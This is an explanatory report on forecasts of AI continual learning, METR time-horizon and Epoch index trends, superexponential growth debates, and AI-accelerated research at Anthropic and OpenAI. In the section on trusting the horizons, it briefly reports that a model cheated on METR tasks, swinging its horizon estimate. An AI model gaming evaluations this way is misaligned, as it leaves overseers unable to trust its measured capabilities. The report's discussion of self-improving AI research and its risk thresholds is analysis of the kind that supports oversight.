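
Even if use and learning reinforced each other across the industry, one company would not necessarily dominate the market. Patel accepts that a company would win outright if it suddenly released a complete solution to continual learning. But he expects progress to be gradual, as it was with models' ability to learn from examples in their context. It became clear with GPT-3 in 2020 that this ability could be powerful, and developers are still improving it. He expects learning on the job to reach human level only five to ten years after the first versions.

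Rivals would have time to catch up. By using an early version, they would learn roughly how it worked and could copy and improve on it. Patel also points out that people had previously predicted runaway leads from chatbot user engagement and from synthetic data, but competition became fiercer. Tunguz's estimate that the leading model stays ahead for about 41 days supports this.

Past competition may be a poor guide, though, because users lose little when they switch from one chatbot with fixed weights to another. An agent that has spent a year learning a company's accounts is harder to replace, and a rival developer that copies the learning method doesn't get that experience. This could tie customers to their agents even if no developer has much better technology than the others. The tie would be weaker if the agent kept what it learned in notes that the customer could give to another agent.

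### Does learning have to happen in the real world?

Some people expect AI companies to skip most of this slow process by having AI improve itself inside a data centre. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this wouldn't produce an AI superhuman at most kinds of work, because nobody gets good at most things without practice. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved only against its developer's tests would look more and more intelligent without becoming much more useful outside the data centre.

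Reed's argument starts from the premise that AI companies lack examples of most kinds of work. The internet contains a lot of code, which is the actual product of programming, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model that has read strategy guides for a board game can write good advice about it and still play badly. Reed argues that more efficient learning would not solve this, because even a model that learns very fast needs data to learn from.

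He also doubts that simulation could supply the missing practice. An AI can't tell whether it is getting better at a skill without real results. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Some of the information also doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will want a new product once someone offers it to them. Reed thinks the same problem would prevent AI researchers in a data centre from inventing a perfect method of continual learning, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on.

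If he is right, putting agents to work is one of the main ways they gain new abilities. That supports the idea that use speeds up learning, but it also means agents can't learn much faster than real-world results arrive.

Reed admits that part of the argument is a guess. Mertens and colleagues' results also suggest that models can do many kinds of work without much practice at each. The models' average success rate ranged only from about 50% on legal tasks to 69% on installation, maintenance and repair. But a model could do all of these tasks at least partly in writing, and Reed would expect models to do best on such tasks.

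His claim about speed is strongest where results arrive late. A company could have a thousand agents launch a thousand products at once and learn far more than from a single launch, but it would still have to wait a year to find out which customers came back after a year.

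## Do measurements show capability speeding up beyond some level?

AI capability has grown faster since about 2024, but the two main measurements show no level of reliability beyond which growth speeds up. Both fit exponential growth whose rate rose once and was otherwise steady. Progress in Anthropic's unreleased models may have sped up again since October 2025. The argument that growth will keep accelerating depends mostly on a guess about very long tasks, and for the first year or so, the predicted curve looks almost the same as steady exponential growth.

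### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR wanted to compare GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with models that write whole programs on a single scale. No single benchmark covers that range. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks and ranked every task by how long it takes a skilled person. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

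Each agent attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's estimated chance of success is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the chance is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

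METR calculates the 50% and 80% time horizons from the same fitted curve, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. If the curve's slope, β, stays the same from one model to the next, both horizons double at the same rate. The 80% series is therefore not a separate measurement of reliability, and neither series measures how often an agent repeats a success on the same task.

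*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, because a model that solves one more task will nearly always fall on the trend line. That may explain why horizons grow by multiples, but the curve doesn't include time, so it can't explain why the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four.

### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

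The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, with 95% confidence intervals where available. The early figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figures for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file. The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's older set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
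|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

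The 50% horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was only 6% longer. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would hardly have noticed the improvement that drew attention to Opus 4.6. A few failures on easy tasks can produce this pattern. When METR removed those failures from Opus 4.6's results, the model's 50% and 80% horizons moved closer together.

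Mythos Preview then more than tripled the 80% horizon within months. That horizon doubled about every two and a half months from GPT-5 to Mythos, but only about every four months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, so the apparent speedup in reliability gains in early 2026 depends on one model.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time depends on which years and which tasks go into the fit. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks and new testing software. Its estimate for models since 2023 was 131 days, down from 165, and its estimate for models since 2024 alone was 89 days.

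Part of that change came from re-measuring existing models. On the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's two January figures. These secondhand numbers don't show that the doubling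 time is still getting shorter, though the new tasks make an exact comparison with January impossible.

For the update, METR also tested the models' judgment, and they did worse. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

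### How far to trust the horizons

Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and had to estimate the times for the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is almost no data to determine the upper end of the curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR researcher David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," as Lee reports. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this set.

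Cheating can affect the estimates even more than the shortage of long tasks. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. At four months per doubling, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated how long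 those tasks take an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions METR's assumption that difficulty increases by the same amount each time the time a task takes humans doubles. When Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

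This affects the two series in opposite ways. The 50% horizon crossed the easy stretch mostly between GPT-4 and o1, when it was growing more slowly. Its growth then sped up where gains were harder, so Fithian's correction makes the acceleration more impressive. The 80% horizon was still inside the easy stretch when GPT-5 came out, so some of its earlier growth probably required less improvement in capability.

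METR's tasks still differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to limitations that METR itself lists: software can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes have serious consequences in few tasks. The last limitation is the most serious for reliability, because an agent can recover in a test from a mistake that would do real damage in an office.

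In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with records of how AI companies use their own agents. He estimates that the horizon for 80% success on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. The benchmark trend implies horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend would predict. Researchers probably give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold the measured horizon down. Even so, a search for a threshold in real work would have to rely on agents that are dependable only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes.

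### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks instead of using the time humans take on tasks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so growth sped up once and has been roughly steady since.

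Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to what METR finds. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule comes from models that appear in both series. Still, the index shows no sign of a second acceleration that METR missed because its tasks were too easy.

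It also shows that whether capability is "speeding up" depends on the scale. A straight line on Epoch's index corresponds to exponential growth in task length, so the same models appear to improve steadily when plotted in index points and faster and faster when plotted in task hours on a linear axis.

### A level of reliability or a new way of training?

Reliability probably did not cause the change in 2024, because agents had not reached a notable level of it by then. At the end of that year, o1 still failed half the time on tasks that take people 40 minutes. Given the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons for the models METR has measured, its 80% horizon would have been around 10 minutes or less. Few owners would have let such an agent work unchecked.

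A change in training fits the dates better. Lee notes that o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and that developers were beginning to use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to work through problems in many steps. METR had already suggested such training as a reason for faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but warned that the boost might come only once and that growth would then slow after developers had made the easy gains.

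The timing is also imperfect evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speedup. Epoch's estimated break comes several months before o1, and spending and computing power were rising too. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, and he saw somewhat faster progress with no very large jumps. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised the rate of progress without setting off a chain reaction.

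### Anthropic since October 2025

Anthropic's internal data show a possible second acceleration. After 11 weeks at the company, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These figures include models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express quotes them in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

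Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well. With so few points after the jump, both readings are reasonable, and they imply quite different speeds for 2027.

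Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two cautions from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. A company can catch up without the frontier moving any faster, which would reconcile Anthropic's steeper line with Epoch's steady one. However, Epoch can only score models it has access to, so its index can't show what has happened since inside the laboratories.

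METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If METR is right, the acceleration fits the self-improvement meaning of the threshold, but nobody has tied it to a particular success rate or horizon. Outsiders can't look for such a link because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains.

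### The case for superexponential growth

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI Futures Project, the group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave exponential and superexponential growth a weight of about 40% each in its 2025 forecasting model.

Its main argument is that an agent has to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from setbacks to go from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, but may need few further skills to go from one week to one year. The group guessed that the second step might be about half as hard as the first, although each involves between five and six doublings of task length. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a doubling takes 53% as long as the one six before it, which roughly matches the guess.

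Another argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts by supposing that an agent eventually does as well as skilled people on tasks of every length. If METR counts only tasks that people can complete, no task would be too long for this agent, and its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an agent ever arrives, growth must have been faster than exponential at some point.

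That argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the curve bends, and it is no evidence for 10%. It also depends on scoring agents against people who succeeded. The people METR timed also failed more often on longer tasks, so an agent that only matched them would have a finite horizon. An infinite horizon requires the total risk of failure to stay below a limit however long the work goes on.

The arithmetic of the group's curve is simple. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first n doublings take

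4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 40 months. The first ten doublings take 26 months, the next ten take nine, and the infinitely many after that take the remaining five. Both curves in the table start at a horizon of one hour.

| Time from the start | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
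|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 30 months | 181 hours | 9,100 hours |
| 36 months | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |
| 40 months | 1,024 hours | Infinite |

Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the second curve rises from about ten weeks of work at month 24 to four and a half years at month 30 and 1,900 years at month 36. Nobody could test an agent on a task that long, and it is hard to say what the number would mean.

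### titotal's objections and the replies

The most detailed criticism of this curve is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal found no good reason to choose this one. With the group's own values, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The curve then reaches infinity after 45 months from any starting horizon, whether one nanosecond or 15 minutes.

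A Reddit user ran the group's simulation with the starting horizon lowered from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median forecast date for an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply was still 2035. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and barely on how good AI is today.

titotal also went through the supporting arguments. The group had said that developers now release models sooner after training them, so true progress was more superexponential than it looked. But if older models waited longer for release, the real gaps between models were longer than the gaps between release dates, and true progress was slower. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove this argument. On skills, titotal doubted that the later doublings are easier, especially for language models, which have far more tutorials and examples to learn from for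 short jobs than for long ones. An amateur can get through a week's programming by copying from guides, while a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

Fithian's later analysis gives titotal some support. Beyond half an hour, each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty. If longer tasks needed ever fewer new skills, those increases should shrink. But METR had few tasks longer than a day, and the group's argument is mainly about tasks that take weeks or months, so the increases could still shrink at those lengths.

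Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes to the write-up, but disagreed with titotal about method. The original model had fixed the reduction at 10% in every run. The June 2025 version let it vary. Titotal welcomed this change but maintained that most of the objections still held. The group's defence against the objection about the curve's absurd final months was that its model stops using the curve once the horizon reaches a chosen level and then switches to another method.

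How much the assumption matters depends heavily on that level. Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at tasks that take a month and a half, and Lifland set it at ten years. The times below are how long the curves take to reach those levels, starting from 15-minute tasks, with a first doubling that takes 4.5 months and no allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Assumption | Tasks of 1.5 months | Tasks of 10 years |
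|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |
| Each doubling takes 5% less time | 36 months | 51 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 45 months | 73 months |

Removing the superexponential assumption delays Jurkovic's date by about 16 months and Lifland's by three years. Keeping the assumption but halving the reduction from 10% to 5% delays Lifland's date by 14 months. No measurement comes close to distinguishing a 5% reduction from a 10% one.

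The early results didn't show whether capability growth was speeding up. When METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* predicted four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 66 minutes, about a quarter of the forecast. Mythos Preview then reached about four hours in early 2026, a few months late. But going from 15 minutes to four hours takes four doublings, and steady exponential growth with a doubling time of about three and a half months would produce the same rise in the same period.

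### Telling a faster exponential from a threshold

The two curves in the table will take time to tell apart. After a year they differ by about 30%, which is small given that the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 11 times the lower end. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six, which METR could detect if it had enough long tasks with measured human times. The doubling time is a better measure to watch. On the superexponential curve it falls by a tenth of a month every month, from 4 months to 2.8 after a year and 1.6 after two, while on a steady exponential it stays constant.

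Even a clear fall in the doubling time wouldn't prove that reliability caused it. A horizon can grow superexponentially without any feedback, for example if an agent's error rate drops by one percentage point every year until it nears zero. More money or a better training method could also shorten the doubling time.

Comparing developers could help test for a threshold, because they reach the same horizon at different times. If progress speeds up at each company once its agents pass an 80% horizon of eight hours, whether in 2026 or 2028, that would be good evidence for a threshold at that level. If every company speeds up at about the same time, whatever horizon its agents have reached, a shared method or a rise in spending is a more likely cause. The test also needs data from repeated attempts at the same tasks, because an agent can reach a longer horizon by becoming capable of new tasks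 without becoming more consistent on old ones.

None of these series isolates continual learning. METR and Epoch compare one model with the next, and developers train each new model in many ways at once. To measure learning from use, METR would have to follow a single agent through months of work and regularly compare it on new tasks with a copy that has had its notes and weight updates removed. If the agent's lead over the copy grew faster after the agent passed a certain success rate, and the same happened with other agents at about the same success rate, that success rate would be a reliability threshold for continual learning.

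## Could more reliable agents speed up AI research itself?

AI agents already help their developers build better AI, and at Anthropic they have probably sped up progress. But the most careful public estimate suggests that this feedback is still too weak to keep research accelerating without more people and computing power. Agents also fail so often that researchers have to keep checking their work, which limits how much time they save.

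To improve a model, a developer tries many changes to its design and training and keeps the ones that work. An agent could write the code for each experiment, run it and analyse the results. If it did so reliably, the developer could test far more changes, including new ways for models to keep learning after release. The best changes would go into the next agent, which would be better at research. All of this could happen inside one company, unlike learning from customers' use.

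### How checking limits the speed-up

Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to run an experiment herself, or three hours to check an agent's version. Even if the agent finishes instantly and never fails, she still spends three hours on each experiment, so she can get through at most 3.3 times as many. A more reliable agent can raise that limit because she doesn't have to check its work as thoroughly, but a faster one can't. If checking takes one hour, the limit rises to ten times as many.

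Failures reduce the benefit further. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability p, and she redoes every failed experiment herself. As a share of the original ten hours, each experiment now takes an average of

0.3 + (1 − p)

The agent saves her time only if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. At 50% success, she works 1.25 times as fast as she did alone.

A researcher could skip checking an agent's work, but a bug in an experiment can make a harmful change look like an improvement. If nobody notices, the change goes into the next model.

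### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November 2026 reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table includes OpenAI's own examples and figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column assumes that checking takes 30% of the original task time and that a person redoes every failed task.

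| Work | Agent's success rate | Researcher's time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 49% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 42% |
| Communication | 69% | 39% |
| Analysis | 58% | 28% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 13% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 5% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | −1% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% | −5% |

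Actual checking times will vary by task, but agents did much better at watching and explaining than at building. They were particularly weak at making training environments, which developers use to teach the next model new skills.

The success rates are rough. In its first post on the subject, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It has since updated the method but still warns that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The rates also don't show whether an agent that succeeds at a task would succeed again.

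In the September post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The November figures show a large gap between being able to do such tasks and doing them dependably. Agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the earlier data, more than half of the successes on tasks of that length needed a human to intervene at least once.

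Researchers are nevertheless using agents much more. Infobae reports that in October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

So far, OpenAI's models don't seem to be improving much faster as a result. The company's version of Epoch's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the best models since late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two indexes use different benchmarks, so even this small difference may not be real.

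### Why success at 80% may have barely moved

In September, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's earlier chart as showing that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were not getting longer. His reading can be correct even if success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

To see how, we can fit the logistic curve that METR uses for time horizons to the success rates for OpenAI's two groups of tasks in each month. If the tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale, the fit gives these horizons.

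| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grows by less than a third. The October curve is flatter because success rates rise proportionally more on longer tasks, so agents still fail fairly often on short ones.

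Two points per curve are too few to estimate the true 80% horizon, especially since it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI uses more data and includes an upward adjustment, so the close match is partly luck. The September and November charts also cover different months and use different methods.

If the 80% horizon has barely moved, researchers can hand over longer tasks but can't cut back much on checking. An agent that completes a three-hour task half the time is useful to a researcher who can recognise a good result quickly, but she still has to check its work.

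### Faster progress at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses ratings made by Anthropic's own models. In September, the company reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two months later, reports a 1.9-fold speed-up, which doesn't necessarily contradict this. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

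Both numbers are uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause. But developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

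Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made half of all research work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research overall would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

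Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But research can accelerate without agents reaching a particular level of reliability. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, so people can still catch many of its mistakes.

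### When would the feedback sustain itself?

AI research could keep accelerating for years just because companies keep adding staff and computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could sustain the acceleration without these additions.

In their model, better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same computing power. That model helps researchers find further improvements, but those improvements also become harder to find. The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

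r × b × c

Here, a 1% increase in research effort improves algorithms by r% in the long run, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. A 1% increase in AI capability raises total research effort, by people and AI together, by b%. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by c%.

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding researchers and computing power. For example, if r is 1.2, b is 0.5 and c is 1, the product is 0.6, so progress would slow without those additions.

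Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product reaches 1 when each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The index is currently rising by about 14 points a year. Over a year, gains of 9% per point would make research 3.3 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it seven times as productive. The feedback is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be for the product to reach 1.

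The 9% figure depends heavily on how accurately engineers judge their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the true figure is rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Anthropic's faster progress doesn't show that the company has crossed the line, because its staff and computing power were also growing.

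In this model, reliability affects b. If a researcher must spend 30% of a task's original time on checking, agents can make her at most 3.3 times as fast, and b shrinks towards zero as she approaches that limit. More capable agents would then add almost nothing to research unless they also needed less checking.

The computing power needed for experiments may also become a limit. Even an agent that writes flawless code has to wait for a computer to run it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments and other training. OpenAI reported record numbers of experiments per researcher in August 2026, but its available computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

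Progress could also come in spurts. If two stages of training each use half the computing power, and agents nearly eliminate what one stage uses, the total falls by only about half. Further gains then depend on the other stage, which agents may be much worse at improving. For example, they may be good at making existing code run faster, which is easy to measure, but poor at inventing new model designs, which take expensive experiments to test.

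Even if the acceleration became self-sustaining, agents could become extremely good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues give a lack of suitable data as one possible reason. AI research could then speed up enormously without producing an agent that learns a bookkeeper's job.

### Automated research or continual learning first?

Daniel Kokotajlo expects automated research to come before continual learning and to lead to it soon afterwards. In his reply to Patel, he suggested that once AI can do all of the research, it might take less than a year to reach advances that now seem years away, including flexible learning on the job.

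Patel finds it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that people have struggled with for most of a century. He compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. If an automated researcher can't learn, running a million copies of it might not achieve much more than running one.

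He also notes that companies are spending money on office skills that an AI researcher wouldn't need, and takes this as a sign that they don't expect automated research to solve the problem soon. This is weak evidence, because companies can sell those skills now, whatever they expect from automated research.

Researchers can discover how to build an ability they lack, contrary to the assumption behind his main objection. Engineers, for example, designed aircraft without being able to fly like birds. An agent could try thousands of changes to a training method and keep those that help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Tests such as *Continual Learning Bench* would give it a score to improve.

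But the objection is stronger for choosing what to try. A good researcher learns from months of failed experiments which ideas deserve more time, while an agent with fixed weights keeps those lessons only in notes. OpenAI researchers told the company that agents still lack "research taste", Infobae reports. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

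Testing can also be slow. It may take a few hours to find out whether a new method makes a model better at programming, but months to find out whether an agent is still learning after half a year in an office. Reed's objection that a data centre doesn't have enough real problems to learn from applies here too.

Agents might still help continual learning arrive sooner without replacing human researchers. If AI assistants doubled the pace of this research, the five to ten years that Patel expects between the first versions and human-level learning would shrink to two and a half to five. But METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and it is much harder to check whether an agent has learned a job over many months.

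## When do forecasters expect continual learning and highly reliable agents?

Forecasts of when AI will learn a job as well as a person does range from 2028 to the mid-2030s. So far, agents have done long tasks on standard tests more reliably than forecasters expected. By December 2026 nobody had solved continual learning in a way that Patel would accept, though one prominent researcher had predicted that it would be solved in 2026. Several of the best-known predictions are too vague to judge.

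### Learning a job as well as a person

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome a list of weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 years after early versions, which he expected in 2026 |

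Patel's 2032 forecast has the clearest wording. It is for an AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human". His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as deeply as a human editor would. An agent that learned this well only in programming wouldn't count.

He stresses that he is very uncertain. He thinks a breakthrough in any given year will become less likely after 2030, because developers can't keep more than quadrupling the computing power used for training each year. If AI hasn't learned to do this by the early 2030s, he thinks the wait could be long.

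Kokotajlo's date for flexible learning depends on automated research coming first. He expected AI to program better than any human by early 2028 and to learn flexibly later that year. Greenblatt expected the same order but later dates. He thought AI would probably automate its own research before it matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job, and his median for when things would start "going crazy" was about 2032.

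In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined a gradual change in which a developer retrains its model every week and then every day, partly on experience from real jobs. In their scenario, a crude version of this is working in early 2027. Cursor was already updating its Composer model every five hours in March 2026, but the measured gains were small, so frequent updates are a poor sign of how well a model learns.

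Karpathy's estimate of about ten years covers more than continual learning. It also includes fixing agents' limited intelligence, their trouble with images and other media, and their inability to use a computer properly. Continual learning could therefore arrive much sooner without contradicting his estimate.

Patel's December estimate implies human-level learning between about 2031 and 2036, so 2032 is now near the early end of his range. He expects significant progress by 2030, with AI companies earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but doesn't expect AI to have automated all knowledge work by then.

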